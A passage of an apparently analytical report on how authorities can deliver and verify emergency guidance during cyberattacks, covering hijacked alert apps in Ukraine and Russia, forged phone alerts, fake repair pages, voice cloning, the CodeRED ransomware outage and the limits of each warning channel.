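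Spanish-language versions of the claim drew on events abroad. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas, a research group, collected more than 2,200 posts and articles about a "worldwide outage" from a single week, which together had over 95 million views. They spread most widely when news and clickbait sites put alarming headlines on articles that debunked the claim further down, according to ABC News' *Misinformation about a FEMA test leveraged distrust in Spanish-speaking communities* (2026). But Joseph Uscinski, a political scientist who studies conspiracy theories, warned Watford against treating viral posts as a sign that public opinion had shifted.

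FEMA announced the test in September. The day before it took place, the agency denied any link to a blackout and said people did not need to do anything, as James (2026) describes in *FEMA Addresses Rumors Ahead Of Today's Emergency Alert Test*. In a more joking Facebook post, FEMA's staff said they loved "a good fan theory" before denying that any "secret emergency" was under way.

FEMA promptly denied the specific rumour and told people they didn't need to do anything. The joke probably amused people who already trusted FEMA, but it may have made frightened people feel mocked. In a week when people had missed flights and couldn't move money, a plainer sentence would have been safer. FEMA could also have mentioned that the test would not reach mobile phones, so that anyone whose phone did sound an alarm would know the test hadn't caused it. It is unknown whether the post changed any minds.

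### Advice to prepare and advice not to

On the Monday, Vice President JD Vance told Americans they did not need to rush out for food and water, though "you have to be prepared for everything", and Mullin also said there was no need to stockpile. Two days later, New York City's emergency managers acknowledged "a lot of talk about emergencies right now" and advised having a plan, gathering supplies and staying informed. San Francisco's fire department recommended three days of food and water for everyone at home, along with medicines, power banks and printed copies of identity documents. A Tennessee county joked about the outages and then gave much the same advice (Skinner, 2026, *Major Cities Update Emergency Advice as Mass Outages, Weather Events Hit US*).

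Vance's message and the San Francisco firefighters' message are compatible, though someone who heard both might reasonably wonder which to believe. It is sensible to keep three days' water at any time, but unwise to buy it all on the same afternoon as everyone else. Hardly anyone explained this. A city could say that no emergency is expected and suggest buying two extra 1.5-litre bottles of water per person each week. After three weeks, every household would have its three days' supply, with little effect on shops' stock.

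Walmart reported that shoppers were stocking up on propane, bottled water and camping gear, according to Mion (2026) in *Walmart shoppers stocked up on emergency supplies after series of tech outages*. At one point Costco's website had sold out of 21 of its 26 expensive generators. But the buying began in late October, more than two weeks before the outages, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Britain and the Pentagon told people to get ready in October*. One survival-goods seller's sales rose 450% from 27 October, mostly to new customers.

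The British government had launched its "Be Ready" campaign on 22 October, and the Pentagon's plans were in the news within days. This timing is weak evidence that official preparedness advice set off the rush, because there were also many reports of cyberattacks in October, and a British campaign is unlikely to have led Americans to buy generators. The rush was also smaller than the headlines suggest. Costco's US sales, excluding petrol, grew 8.1% in the four weeks to 1 November, no faster than earlier in its financial year, although an outside analyst thought growth had picked up in the last week of October.

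### What household guides recommend

Several governments have encouraged people to prepare before anything fails. Sweden sent *In Case of Crisis or War* to every household in late 2024, and the Dutch government mailed a booklet to about 8.5 million homes a year later. France put its guide, *Tous responsables* ("Everyone responsible"), online in November 2025. In the United States, Fairfax County, Virginia, has a *Community Emergency Response Guide* with separate pages for each hazard.

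| Guidance | Supplies for | Cash | Radio | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | At least a week | Yes, in different denominations | Battery, solar or wind-up | Passwords, updates and backups |
| Netherlands | 72 hours | €70 per adult, €30 per child | Battery or wind-up | A possible cause of long outages |
| France | 72 hours | Yes | Battery | Everyday digital security |
| EU strategy, 2025 | At least 72 hours | Left to member states | Left to member states | One reason to prepare |
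| UK, "Be Ready" | Three days | Yes | Battery or wind-up, in earlier official advice | One of the emergencies it covers |
| Fairfax County, cyberattack pages | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Updates, passwords, disconnecting infected devices |

The European guides treat a cyberattack mainly as something that cuts off power, water or payments, so their advice is about substitutes. Fairfax County's cyberattack pages treat it as a computer problem, although they are unusual in mentioning thermostats, refrigerators and security systems. Their advice during an attack is to disconnect an infected device, tell the IT department if at work, and go to the police about lost data. This assumes the owner can tell that a thermostat is infected, and the pages do not mention that disconnecting it may stop the heating.

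Sweden's booklet has the strongest advice on false information. It lists questions for checking a source and states in advance that any report of Sweden giving up resistance is false. An authority could give a similar advance warning for cyberattacks by telling people now which requests it will never make.

None of these guides appears to have separate instructions for an attack carried out by AI. Fairfax County's comes closest, with a brief mention that a hacker may be a person or an automated "bot". The omission matters little for water and cash, which are useful whoever the attacker is. The lack of advice on connected devices is more serious. Each booklet could add a line suggesting that people learn, before an incident, how to operate their heating, front door and car without an app.

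Some evidence supports the cash advice. *Keep calm and carry cash* (2025), by Francesca Faella and Alejandro Zamora-Pérez of the European Central Bank, examined demand for banknotes in recent crises, including the Iberian blackout, and found that people turn to cash when other ways of paying look unreliable. That is a reason to keep some at home beforehand, since cash machines need electricity and a network.

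### Whether booklets change what people do

When every home receives a booklet, its effect is hard to measure because there is no comparison group. In the most useful experiment, a small one reported in *Improving Latino Disaster Preparedness Using Social Networks* (2009), David Eisenman and colleagues divided 231 Latino residents of Los Angeles County into two groups. One group received printed material by post, while the other met in small groups to talk about preparing, with a trained leader from the community. Three months later, the researchers asked people who had previously lacked each preparedness item whether they now had it.

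| Now had | Posted material | Group discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency water | 66.7% | 93.3% |
| Emergency food | 60.6% | 91.7% |
| A family communication plan | 42.3% | 70.4% |

Discussion clearly worked better than posted material. The results for the posted material also look impressive, but there was no comparison group that received nothing, and being interviewed about your water supply is quite a strong hint to buy water. The participants had also volunteered, and they reported their own preparations. An unsolicited booklet would surely have less effect than these results suggest.

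Other research also supports contact with people over printed material. Michele Wood, Dennis Mileti and colleagues (2012) surveyed American households and found that people prepared more when they had heard about specific actions from several sources and had seen others take them. Helene Joffe and colleagues (2019) ran practical workshops on earthquakes and house fires in Seattle and Izmir, Turkey, and preparedness improved in both cities.

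Workshops for a whole country would cost far more than posting the booklet. A cheaper compromise would be to post it and then get employers, schools and places of worship to spend half an hour on it, starting with the people who would struggle most without power or a phone. None of these studies covered cyberattacks, but a family stores water the same way for a cyberattack as for an earthquake.

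## Fake warnings and how to check a real one

When a warning arrives, a household has to decide whether to believe it. This is hard during a cyberattack because the attackers who broke into the heating controllers may also have broken into the alert system.

### Four kinds of fake

The hardest fake warning to spot is one that an attacker sends from an authority's own hijacked system. Checking the sender's name doesn't help, because the name is genuine.

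A spoofed message is a fake that looks official. It can arrive by text, email or phone alert. Checking the sender's name is not enough to spot one. In a text message, the name is a label that doesn't prove who sent it, and some phones will group a forged text with real ones that carried the same name.

Attackers can use a forged voice or video to imitate a mayor or minister people would recognise. A fake repair page offers to fix the fault people are worried about, and it catches those who are trying to do the right thing. The padlock in the browser only means that the connection to the site is private, and a criminal's site can have one too.

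| Fake | Protection it defeats | What can still work |
|---|---|---|
| Hijacked official channel | Checking who sent the message | A second channel that the attacker doesn't control |
| Spoofed message | Looking at the sender's name | A digital signature, or contacting the sender by a route one already knew |
| Forged voice or video | Recognising the person | Looking for the same statement where that official normally publishes |
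| Fake repair page | Judging a site by its design or padlock | The device's own update menu |

Attackers can hack a real news outlet and use it to spread a forged message. In March 2022, hackers used the website of a real Ukrainian television channel to post a forged video in which President Zelensky appeared to tell Ukrainians to surrender.

### Ukraine and Russia, November 2026

Air Alert is a phone app that warns Ukrainians of missiles, drones and chemical hazards, even when the phone is on silent. It had 6.6 million active users in January 2026 (Antoniuk, 2026, *Russian and Ukrainian hackers hijack emergency apps to spread fake nuclear attack warnings*). The security company Ajax Systems developed the app, and Ukraine's digital ministry supports it.

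The app began warning of radiation, a chemical threat and street fighting in Kyiv at about 10:48 p.m. on Sunday 1 November 2026, according to The Insider's *Hackers send nuclear attack alerts to app users in Russia and Ukraine* (2026). A reporter at Antoniuk's news service received several of these warnings, which looked genuine and came in the familiar voice the app uses for real emergencies. The authorities had also been warning of another large Russian strike in the coming days, so a frightening alert was not absurd.

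Another message, written in Russian, ended with "Don't worry, the Oreshnik is coming!", according to Meduza's *Emergency alert apps hacked in Russia and Ukraine, sending false warnings* (2026). The Oreshnik is a Russian missile that can carry nuclear warheads. The message linked to the Telegram channel of Hitcore Corp, a previously unknown group that claimed responsibility for the attack.

Officials used other channels to deny the alerts. The Air Force wrote on Telegram that there was no radiation threat. The Center for Countering Disinformation, a government body, asked people not to follow links or share unverified information. Kyiv's city administration said that its own app and street loudspeakers were working normally. All three statements appear in InternetUA's *"Радіаційна небезпека!" і "Вуличні бої!"* (2026), a Ukrainian news article time-stamped 11:34 p.m., 46 minutes after the first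 false warning. The city's message was the most useful because it added that Kyiv was not under an air raid alert at that moment, which people needed to know, beyond the fact that the app had been hacked, to decide whether to go to a shelter.

The developers switched off notifications and suspended the service. Three days later, they said in 24 Канал's *Разработчики приложения "Воздушная тревога" дали подробный комментарий о взломе приложения* (2026) that the intruders had reached the duty operator's control panel but not the software on people's phones, and that notifications were back within two hours. During the outage, millions of people in a country at war had to get their warnings elsewhere. 24 Канал's *Жодної радіаційної загрози немає* (2026) reports that the digital ministry published four steps for doing so. The first was to turn on the phone's built-in emergency alerts, which use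 cell broadcast, a message that mobile masts send to every phone in an area at once.

Some sirens in the Lviv region played the radiation signal that night, according to *Фейкова ядерна тривога і сирени* (2026) from the local news site Твоє місто. The developers say their platform connects the operator's panel to the phone apps and a system of sirens, so the false signal may have come from the same panel, although they don't confirm this. The State Emergency Service said the national warning system was working normally, but a person in Lviv who saw the alert and then heard a siren would reasonably have taken the siren as confirmation. Another warning service, eTryvoga, also had to suspend its automatic warnings.

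The Russian attack came about three hours after the Ukrainian one, at around 2:45 a.m. Moscow time. Users of the emergencies ministry's app received a warning that nuclear warheads had been launched across all of Russia, with instructions to collect three weeks' food and shelter in their basements. The message also contained a lot of swearing. The "delivery system" it named is actually a Ukrainian drone for shooting down other drones. The Insider counted identical warnings in at least ten regions, and the ministry later put the number at 33.

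The warnings also appeared on the ministry's channels on Telegram and Max, another messaging service, so anyone who checked the app against the Telegram channel could have found the same false warning there. The ministry said that its sirens, loudspeakers, text messages and broadcasts were unaffected, and that the app was only a supplementary source. Ukraine's Air Force spokesman said much the same of Air Alert, in InternetUA's *Російська хакерська атака на "Повітряну тривогу"* (2026). Users who rely on an app don't think of it as supplementary, even if that is its official role.

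Accounts differ on whether the two attacks were linked. Antoniuk presents the attack on the Russian app as retaliation and reports that DC8044, a hacking group that says it is based in Kyiv, claimed it. *Fake warnings of nuclear attack posted on hacked Russian and Ukrainian emergency apps* (2026), a CNN report reprinted by Egypt Independent, calls the link unclear, and The Insider says there is no confirmation that the same people organised both. Retaliation would normally involve different people, so Antoniuk and The Insider could both be right. Three hours is a short time to break into a ministry's app and write a message, which suggests that the attackers either worked fast or already had access. None of these accounts attributes either attack to AI.

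### How people reacted

Few people seem to have believed the messages. The reactions CNN found were mostly jokes. An official of the Center for Countering Disinformation said that Ukrainians had largely stayed calm, and that such attacks aim to spread distrust as well as disrupt a service (Чиренко, 2026, *В ЦПД пояснили, навіщо хакери зламали додаток "Повітряна тривога"*). The official had an interest in saying that people stayed calm, and people who post jokes may not be typical. Still, there were no reports of mass flight.

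The damage to trust is harder to see. One Russian user deleted the ministry's app and wrote, "It's complete nonsense, of course, but what if it weren't?" In Ukraine, a rumour spread that the hackers had taken the locations of people who used the Air Alert app. Its developers replied that the app collects no personal data and that the rumour was a ploy to make people delete it. If one in twenty users deleted it for good, 330,000 people would lose one way of hearing about an incoming missile.

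Dallas is probably a better guide than Ukraine to what would happen elsewhere, because Ukrainians have had years of practice with alerts and can check several other sources. Shortly before midnight on 7 April 2017, somebody set off all 156 of Dallas's storm sirens when there was no storm. Residents had nowhere obvious to check the warning, so they called the emergency number, which other people needed for fires and heart attacks. They made more than 4,400 calls in about three and a half hours, and some waited six minutes for an answer.

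### Forged phone alerts

Directing Air Alert's users to cell broadcast was sensible, but cell broadcast alerts can be faked. In *This is Your President Speaking* (2019), Gyuhong Lee and colleagues at the University of Colorado Boulder and KAIST, a South Korean university, imitated a mobile mast in a shielded laboratory and sent false presidential alerts to ordinary phones. The phones displayed the alerts because they could not check whether they came from a real network. The researchers estimated that four small portable transmitters could reach nearly everyone in a 50,000-seat stadium, with a success rate of 90%.

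The stadium figure comes from modelling, because testing this on a crowd would be illegal. Evangelos Bitsikas and Christina Pöpper (2022) later found similar weaknesses in 5G, so newer phones don't solve the problem.

However, the attack needs radio equipment near the victims, which software spreading through thermostats on another continent can't supply. Forged alerts of this kind could cause a crush at a football match, but breaking into the system that sends the alerts, as happened with Air Alert, would be a far more effective way to mislead a whole country.

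### Fake fixes after the CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. It was an accident, but criminals were offering fake repairs within a day. CrowdStrike found a fake "hotfix", with instructions in Spanish, that let the attackers control the computer. Another fake repair was a document that copied Microsoft's recovery advice and stole passwords. A third posed as an update and erased the victim's files. Other people emailed or telephoned, pretending to be CrowdStrike staff.

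There is no good count of how many people fell for these. Most of the affected computers belonged to organisations with IT departments, which would have been harder to fool than a household whose heating had stopped.

The real repair also looked suspicious. People had to start the computer in a special mode and delete a system file, and on many machines they first had to type in a 48-digit recovery key. Microsoft soon offered a downloadable tool that did this work. Anyone who had learned that genuine fixes never involve codes or downloads would have rejected the real repair.

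If an AI-enabled attack stopped a popular heating controller, fake fixes would probably appear sooner and in more languages, because a plausible repair page now takes very little work to make. The manufacturer should have a page ready to tell people whether a fix exists. Long before the repair is ready, it can usefully post the message "There is no fix yet. Do not install anything that claims to be one."

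### Recognising a forged voice or face

Most people can't reliably tell a cloned voice from a real one. Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid (2025) found that listeners thought a cloned voice and the real person's voice were the same speaker about 80% of the time. They correctly identified cloned voices as AI-made only about 60% of the time.

Nadine Lavan and colleagues (2025) got an even less encouraging result. Their listeners judged 58% of cloned voices and 62% of real ones to be human. Suppose someone heard 100 real messages and 100 cloned ones, and judged them by ear at those rates. They would accept 62 real messages and 58 fakes, so a message they accepted would have about a 52% chance of being real. They would also reject 38 genuine warnings. Listening carefully is therefore close to tossing a coin, and it does added harm because people feel they are using judgement.

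Video is little better. Alexander Diel and colleagues (2024) combined 56 papers and put people's average accuracy at 57% for video and 62% for audio, neither clearly above chance. In 2025 iProov, an identity-checking company that sells protection against fakes, tested 2,000 people in Britain and the United States on real and fake pictures and videos, and reported that only 0.1% got every answer right. A perfect score is hard to get even for people who usually spot fakes, since someone who is right 80% of the time will get ten in a row only about one time in nine.

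Participants in these experiments knew that some of the material was fake, which people at home would not know. But they mostly heard strangers, while many residents know their mayor's voice well. The tools for making fakes have improved since then, so the results probably overstate how well listeners would do today.

Criminals already use cloned voices to imitate officials. The FBI warned in May 2025 that someone was impersonating senior American officials in texts and AI-made voice messages. That summer, an impostor used an imitation of Secretary of State Marco Rubio to contact three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress. These messages went to individuals, and the real official would more easily notice and deny a forged broadcast to the public.

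A denial doesn't fully remove a fake video's influence. In experiments by Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky, people watched a forged video confession after a warning that it was fake, and many were still influenced by it, including some who believed the warning. A denial should therefore also include the correct instruction, such as "Your tap water is safe to drink," so that people have something to act on.

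### Signing a message

A digital signature is a number that the sender's computer works out from a message and a secret key. A phone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly those words. If a forger changes a word, the check fails.

American agencies already sign the alerts they submit to FEMA's system, but phones don't receive the signature. Lee and colleagues proposed sending alerts with a signature that phones could check. Network operators and phone makers would have to agree on how to do this, and a visitor's phone would need the keys of the country it was in. Older phones might never be able to check the signatures.

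Signatures would help a lot against spoofed messages but very little against a hijacked channel. If Air Alert had signed everything that left the operator's panel, it would have signed the nuclear warning too. A better protection against hijacking is to have a second person approve any nationwide alert from a separate machine, as Hawaii decided to do after an accidental missile alert in 2018. This delays each alert by about a minute and requires a second person to be awake.

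### Checking on another channel

The November attacks show that a second channel can help people check a warning, but that the choice of channel matters. Kyiv's app and the Air Force's Telegram channel gave people correct information within the hour, while the Lviv sirens and the Russian ministry's Telegram channel repeated the false warning. Two channels are independent only if one break-in can't reach both, which the public has no way of knowing. Authorities should check beforehand how channels are connected and recommend two that share neither a supplier nor a login.

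The second channel also needs to carry information about the alert. If a real alert goes out and the official website has nothing about it for an hour, people who check will conclude that the alert was fake. *AI Is Outpacing NATO’s Hybrid Defense Playbook* (2026), from the American research institute FDD, describes a NATO exercise in Poland in which attackers paired blackouts and a banking failure with AI-generated posts telling people that their government couldn't help. A German officer observed of the exercise that officials in different ministries tend not to coordinate what they tell people. FDD recommends that NATO also rehearse attacks on public communications themselves.

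Finally, the channel for checking a warning has to handle everyone who will use it. After the Dallas sirens, guidance should not suggest calling the emergency number to check. Radio is much better because extra listeners don't slow it down.

### Instructions that need no link, code, payment or download

A forger usually wants something, such as a password, money or control of the device. If genuine warnings never require a link, a code, a payment or a download, people can tell that a message that requires one is fake. The rule also helps the people in START's focus groups who feared that a link in an alert might carry a virus.

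Some genuine alerts include a link, which is useful to people who want to know more, but an alert need not require anyone to open it. People can safely follow the alert without the link if the text contains the whole instruction and the web address is short enough to type.

Device repairs are an exception, because an update is a download. When Air Alert returned in full on 13 November, its developers told people to update it by hand or reinstall it from Apple's or Google's app store, according to The Village Україна's *Застосунок «Повітряна тривога» відновив роботу після кібератаки* (2026). Naming the store is much safer than sending a link to the file, since people can open the store themselves. Similarly, telling thermostat owners to "Open the settings menu and choose Update" can't lead anyone to a criminal's website. This advice still assumes that the update system is secure.

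Guidance should be similarly careful about codes. A repair may require people to type a recovery key into their own computer, but it never requires them to read the key out to a caller.

### Saying in advance what authorities will never ask

In 2022 Ukraine gave an advance warning much like the one about surrender in Sweden's booklet. Two weeks before the forged Zelensky video appeared, a government centre warned that Russia might release one. When it came, few people took it seriously, and Zelensky answered with a real video the same day. The forgery was also crude, with a head that didn't quite fit the body, so it's impossible to say how much the warning helped.

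Guidance for a cyberattack might include a short list of things officials will never ask people to do: pay, read out a password or code, install anything from a link, or let a caller control their computer. Every agency then has to follow it, because if even one council texted residents a link to "register your affected device", people would learn that the rule has exceptions.

Attackers can read the list too, and a capable one would write a fake warning that broke none of its rules, such as "Turn off your heating controller immediately and leave it off until further notice." This message asks for no money and contains no link, but in January it could leave thousands of homes cold. Recipients could detect the fake only by checking another channel. This kind of forgery is the most worrying in an AI-enabled attack, because software that has taken over the controllers can also identify which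 instruction would do the most harm.

### What a check is worth

Suppose people receive 100 real warnings and 100 fake ones, and use a check that passes 95% of the real warnings and 10% of the fakes. Then 95 real warnings and 10 fakes pass, so a warning that passes is about 90% likely to be real. The check also rejects 5 real warnings and takes time to use.

The result depends heavily on how common fakes are. If *r* is the share of all messages that are real, the chance that a message that passes the check is real is 0.95*r* / (0.95*r* + 0.10(1 − *r*)).

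| Share of messages that are real | Chance that a passed message is real | Chance that a rejected message is real |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 51% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 90% | 5% |
| 99% | 99.9% | 85% |

The bottom row represents ordinary times, when nearly all alerts that claim to be official are real, so most of the messages this check rejects are real too. The top row is closer to a week in which criminals are sending millions of fake repairs. In that week, a message that passes the check is only slightly more likely than not to be real.

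Requiring a message to pass two independent checks would let through only 1% of fakes. With equal numbers of real and fake messages, one that passed both would be about 99% likely to be real. But together, the checks would reject nearly 10% of genuine warnings. If both relied on the same hijacked panel, the second would add no protection.

Whether to check first also depends on what the message asks people to do, because that affects the harm from obeying a fake (*F*) and the harm from ignoring a real warning (*L*). Compared with obeying every message, the check prevents 90% of the harm from fakes but causes people to ignore 5% of real warnings. If *r* is the share of messages that are real, and leaving aside the time the check takes, checking is worthwhile when 0.90(1 − *r*)*F* is greater than 0.05*rL*. When half of messages are real, checking is worthwhile if ignoring a real warning is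 less than 18 times as harmful as obeying a fake. When 99% are real, it is worthwhile only if obeying a fake is more than 5.5 times as harmful as ignoring a real warning.

People who receive a nuclear alert should go down to the basement first and check it from there, because a false alert means an unpleasant half-hour, while ignoring a real one could be fatal. They should check a "repair" before installing it, since a fake can empty a bank account and a real one can usually wait ten minutes. They don't need to check anything before moving away from a car that has started by itself, but they should check any caller who wants remote access to fix it.

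The percentages are invented, and no one seems to have measured them for emergency alerts. But the time it takes to check a warning is a real constraint. Ukraine's Air Force spokesman said ballistic missiles fly so fast that even the app has trouble warning people in time. A two-minute check is impossible in that situation, but someone deciding whether to replace a router can take a week to check.

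### Whether teaching distrust weakens real alerts

Teaching people only that messages may be fake probably makes them doubt real ones too. Emma Hoes and colleagues (2024) tested fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation on more than 6,000 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. These made people less inclined to believe false statements, but also true ones. Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham (2023) reanalysed studies of two games that teach players to spot misinformation, and found that players became more likely to call things false without getting better at telling true from false.

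Training in spotting fake emails has a poor record too. Grant Ho and colleagues (2025) followed about 19,500 employees of a California health system through eight months of simulated scams. Trained staff fell for them only 1.7% less often than untrained staff.

All this research concerned news or office email, where doubting a true item does little harm. Doubting a real alert could be much more harmful. The table above suggests how a campaign might backfire. If it made people reject 10% of real warnings instead of 5%, in a year when 99% of alerts were real, the additional real warnings they ignored would far outnumber any fakes the campaign helped them catch.

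There is also a good argument for telling people how to check a warning. They will hear about hijacked alerts anyway, and someone who has no way to check may distrust them all, like the Russian user who deleted the app. Telling people where to check is different from telling them to be suspicious. An authority can give this advice in two sentences: "If a warning says your life is in danger, get to safety first, then check local radio. If a message asks for money, a code or a download, check before you do anything." A trial could have people read either these sentences or a general warning about fakes, then show them real and forged alerts and count how many real ones each group ignored.

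People should also be able to get a warning without verifying their identity. When Air Alert's map of incoming drones and missiles came back, users had to identify themselves through Diia, the government's app, to see it. The Air Force had insisted on this so that only verified people could follow the targets. The alerts and a new map of shelters needed no login.

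## How the guidance reaches people

A cyberattack may disable the channel an authority normally uses to send emergency guidance to the public.

| Channel | What it needs | How much it can say | Where it can aim | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell broadcast | Working masts, a link from the authority to the phone networks, phones that are on | 360 characters in the US | An area | Phones outside the area show it, and phones without a signal don't |
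| Text or recorded call | Masts or phone lines, and a list of numbers | A few sentences | Anyone on the list | Old numbers, slow delivery, easy forgery |
| App | Internet, the app's supplier, a user who has installed it | Several pages, with maps and pictures | Users in an area, or owners of a product | The supplier goes down or someone hijacks it |
| Radio and television | A transmitter with power and a working receiver | Several minutes of speech | The station's whole coverage area | Nobody is listening |
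| Siren | Power or batteries, and a control link | Nothing, or a sentence by loudspeaker | A neighbourhood | People don't know what it means |
| Website | Internet at both ends | Anything | People who look | It gets too many visitors, or none |
| Door-to-door or community contact | People with time | A conversation | One household | It is slow |

The channels also differ in speed. A cell broadcast takes no longer to reach a million phones than to reach ten. A text service contacts each number separately, so at 500 messages a second it would take nearly three hours to reach five million phones. Fifty teams knocking on doors, at three minutes per home, would take ten hours to reach 10,000 homes.

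American radio and television stations carry official warnings through the Emergency Alert System. In the 2023 nationwide test, 20,682 broadcasters, cable companies and other providers took part, according to the FCC's *Wireless Emergency Alerts; the Emergency Alert System* (2026), a set of proposals from the US communications regulator. Everyone watching a channel sees the alert, even people outside the affected area. Officials in King County, Washington, told the FCC that an alert there would cover six counties and 4.5 million people. During the Los Angeles wildfires of January 2025, authorities avoided the system for evacuation orders because it might have alarmed people in safe areas or sent them towards the fire. This wide reach is less of a problem when the owners of a hijacked device live all over the country. Radio also works without the internet, as Spaniards found in the 2025 blackout.

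### Cell broadcast and its limits

American phone companies must deliver a cell broadcast to the whole target area and no more than a tenth of a mile beyond it. Cell towers can't target an area that precisely, so each phone compares its own position with the coordinates in the message and stays silent if it is outside the area. A phone with location services turned off can't make this comparison, so it shows every alert it receives.

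In 2022 the FCC worked with 37 emergency agencies to test whether phones suppress alerts meant for other areas. More than two-thirds of the phones able to check their location against the alert area still displayed alerts they should have suppressed. Phone companies told the FCC that the main cause was disabled location services. People may also miss an alert meant for them. One large phone company repeats each alert every minute while it is in force, but some send it only once, so a person whose phone has no signal at that moment never sees it. The FCC has asked whether it should require companies to repeat alerts every minute.

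Targeting cell broadcasts more precisely would do little for a warning about a device, because they target places and the people who need to act are the owners of a particular model. Suppose attackers target a heating controller found in 500,000 of a country's 25 million homes. A national alert would interrupt 49 homes without the controller for every one with it, and alerting a smaller area would leave that ratio much the same unless the owners lived close together.

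The manufacturer can reach owners more precisely through its app or by email. But if it has current details for only 60% of them, it will miss 200,000 homes. An attacker who controls its systems could also send their own messages. If people could be injured, an authority should use cell broadcast anyway and name the product in the first few words, so that everyone else can stop reading. If no one could be injured, the manufacturer's contact list, the news and a web page where people can look up their model should be enough.

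### The CodeRED attack

CodeRED was a commercial service that American counties, towns and police forces used to send warnings by phone call, text, email and app. The company said more than 10,000 communities used it, according to Government Technology. Many authorities also used it to reach IPAWS, the federal gateway that passes alerts to mobile networks and broadcasters.

The criminal group INC Ransom later said that it had broken into the CodeRED emergency notification system on 1 November 2025 and encrypted files on 10 November, after ransom talks failed. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber-Attack Disrupts OnSolve CodeRED Emergency Notification System* reports this claim and says that local governments across 15 states issued notices to residents. Crisis24, the company behind CodeRED, took the service offline on 10 November and later shut the old platform down permanently, according to CyberScoop's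 *Crisis24 shuts down emergency notification system in wake of ransomware attack*.

The company was slow to explain the outage. Weld County, Colorado, heard about it a day late, and by 14 November nobody at CodeRED had returned its calls or emails (Weld County, *CodeRED Alert System offline; no impacts to 9-1-1*, 2025). That same day, Los Alamos County relayed a CodeRED executive's assurance that there was no sign of stolen customer data (*CodeRED system limited due to security event*, 2025). Crisis24 later told customers that the attackers had taken data that might include names, addresses, phone numbers and passwords. Residents were advised to change any password they had used elsewhere. St. Mary's County Government (2026) in Maryland relayed a further update that the exposed passwords were old and inactive.

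The disruption then spread to a channel the attackers hadn't touched, because FEMA cut off authorities that connected to IPAWS through CodeRED as a precaution. Stanton County EMA's *Local Wireless Emergency Alerts Are Unavailable* (2025) explains that the Nebraska county could no longer send its own evacuation notices to mobile phones, though weather service alerts still worked. The county planned to use sirens, local media, its websites, the sheriff's office and fire crews instead.

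Other places had different substitutes:

- Beltrami County, Minnesota, could ask the state to send phone alerts, which took longer, and it had no way to place recorded calls, according to Muller (2025), in *CodeRED Decommissioned*.
- Buncombe County, North Carolina, also relied on the state or FEMA, and asked news outlets and community partners to spread urgent information, according to 828 News NOW.
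- Nevada County was one of twelve counties and six cities affected in California. It listed cell broadcast, radio, television, social media and its website, as YubaNet reports.
- Weld County had a standing agreement with a neighbouring authority in Larimer County, which stood ready to send its alerts.
- Douglas County, Colorado, knocked on doors. The official in charge called this neither effective nor efficient in CBS News' *Colorado county launches new emergency alert system*.

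Fort Worth, Texas, said in its *Emergency Management & Communications Alert* (2025) that its backup arrangements would let it keep sending cell broadcasts. Sonoma County, California (2025), reported no interruption. These reports mostly describe plans, and there is little evidence of how well the backups would have handled a large evacuation.

Recovery took between a few weeks and about five months. Weld County could send alerts again by 16 December (Weld County, *Crisis24 to serve as emergency notification system for residents*). Buncombe County announced its replacement system on 31 March 2026 (Marge, 2026, *Buncombe's Emergency Alerts Are Back*). Spokane County, Washington, followed in April. Only 15% of Spokane's residents had registered before the attack, and they all had to register again (Nadvornick, 2026, *Spokane County revives its ALERT Spokane emergency system*).

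Even counties that stayed with Crisis24 lost subscribers, because the company's usable backup dated from 31 March 2025. Anyone who had signed up in the seven months before the attack was missing from it. Lee County, Mississippi, sent a test at noon on 27 December and asked people who hadn't received it to register again, according to the City of Tupelo's *Code Red Alert Registration*. This method is reasonable, but it works only for people who knew about the test.

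If a county used CodeRED for calls, texts, emails, its app and cell broadcast, one company's failure could stop all five channels. An authority can find this weakness by listing the supplier, login, internet connection and power supply that each channel depends on. A second route into IPAWS through different software would have helped most of these counties. Money is an obstacle. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Emergency Alert System*, several US counties can't send IPAWS alerts at all, reportedly because of the cost. An agreement with a neighbour, like Weld County's, is probably cheaper, but the neighbour would need to use a different supplier.

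No AI system is known to have carried out the CodeRED attack, and the attackers wanted money. An attacker who wanted to silence warnings could time a similar break-in to coincide with something worse. CISA's *911 Cybersecurity Best Practices Package* (2023) warns that someone who reaches a local government's network of connected sensors might be able to move from there into its alert system, if the two are linked.

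### Switching off the device that brings the next message

A household that switches off its router as advised and has no mobile signal can receive further guidance only through ordinary radio, sirens and neighbours.

An authority that asks people to disconnect from the internet has to arrange its next message first. The instruction should name a radio station and a time for the next update, because people can't look these up once they are offline. Where it is safe, the instruction can also give an end time, such as "Switch off your router until 9 pm", so that nobody stays disconnected just because they missed the all-clear.

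The station also needs to work without the internet. The FCC has proposed letting broadcasters handle emergency alerts with ordinary software instead of dedicated equipment, but only if the software runs at the local studio or transmitter. A station that depended on a distant data centre could lose its alerts in the same outage that affects its listeners. Los Alamos has its own AM station for incident updates. The county didn't try to use CodeRED during a separate communications outage on 11 November 2025 because it had learned from residents that calls and emails were hard to receive during such outages.

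### People whom a standard alert misses

A deaf person won't hear a siren or the radio, and a blind person may miss text scrolling across a television screen. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs across Text and Audio Modalities for Accessible Disaster Assistance* (2026) notes that sirens, radio, television and phone alerts all have well-documented problems reaching people with sensory, cognitive or language barriers.

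Symbols are one possible remedy, though the evidence conflicts. The FCC cites work by New York City's alert service and Cornell Tech in which a symbol for the type of incident doubled comprehension. It also cites a study of sixteen deaf people who communicated mostly in American Sign Language, in which symbols didn't improve understanding of the event or the advice. A cyberattack is harder to draw than a flood, but a symbol such as a crossed-out tap would at least show people what not to use.

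Speech can help people who can't read the screen. The US Geological Survey wants phones to read earthquake alerts aloud, which is easy because the text never changes. An alert about a controller with a long model number would be harder to follow by ear, so the product's everyday name should come first.

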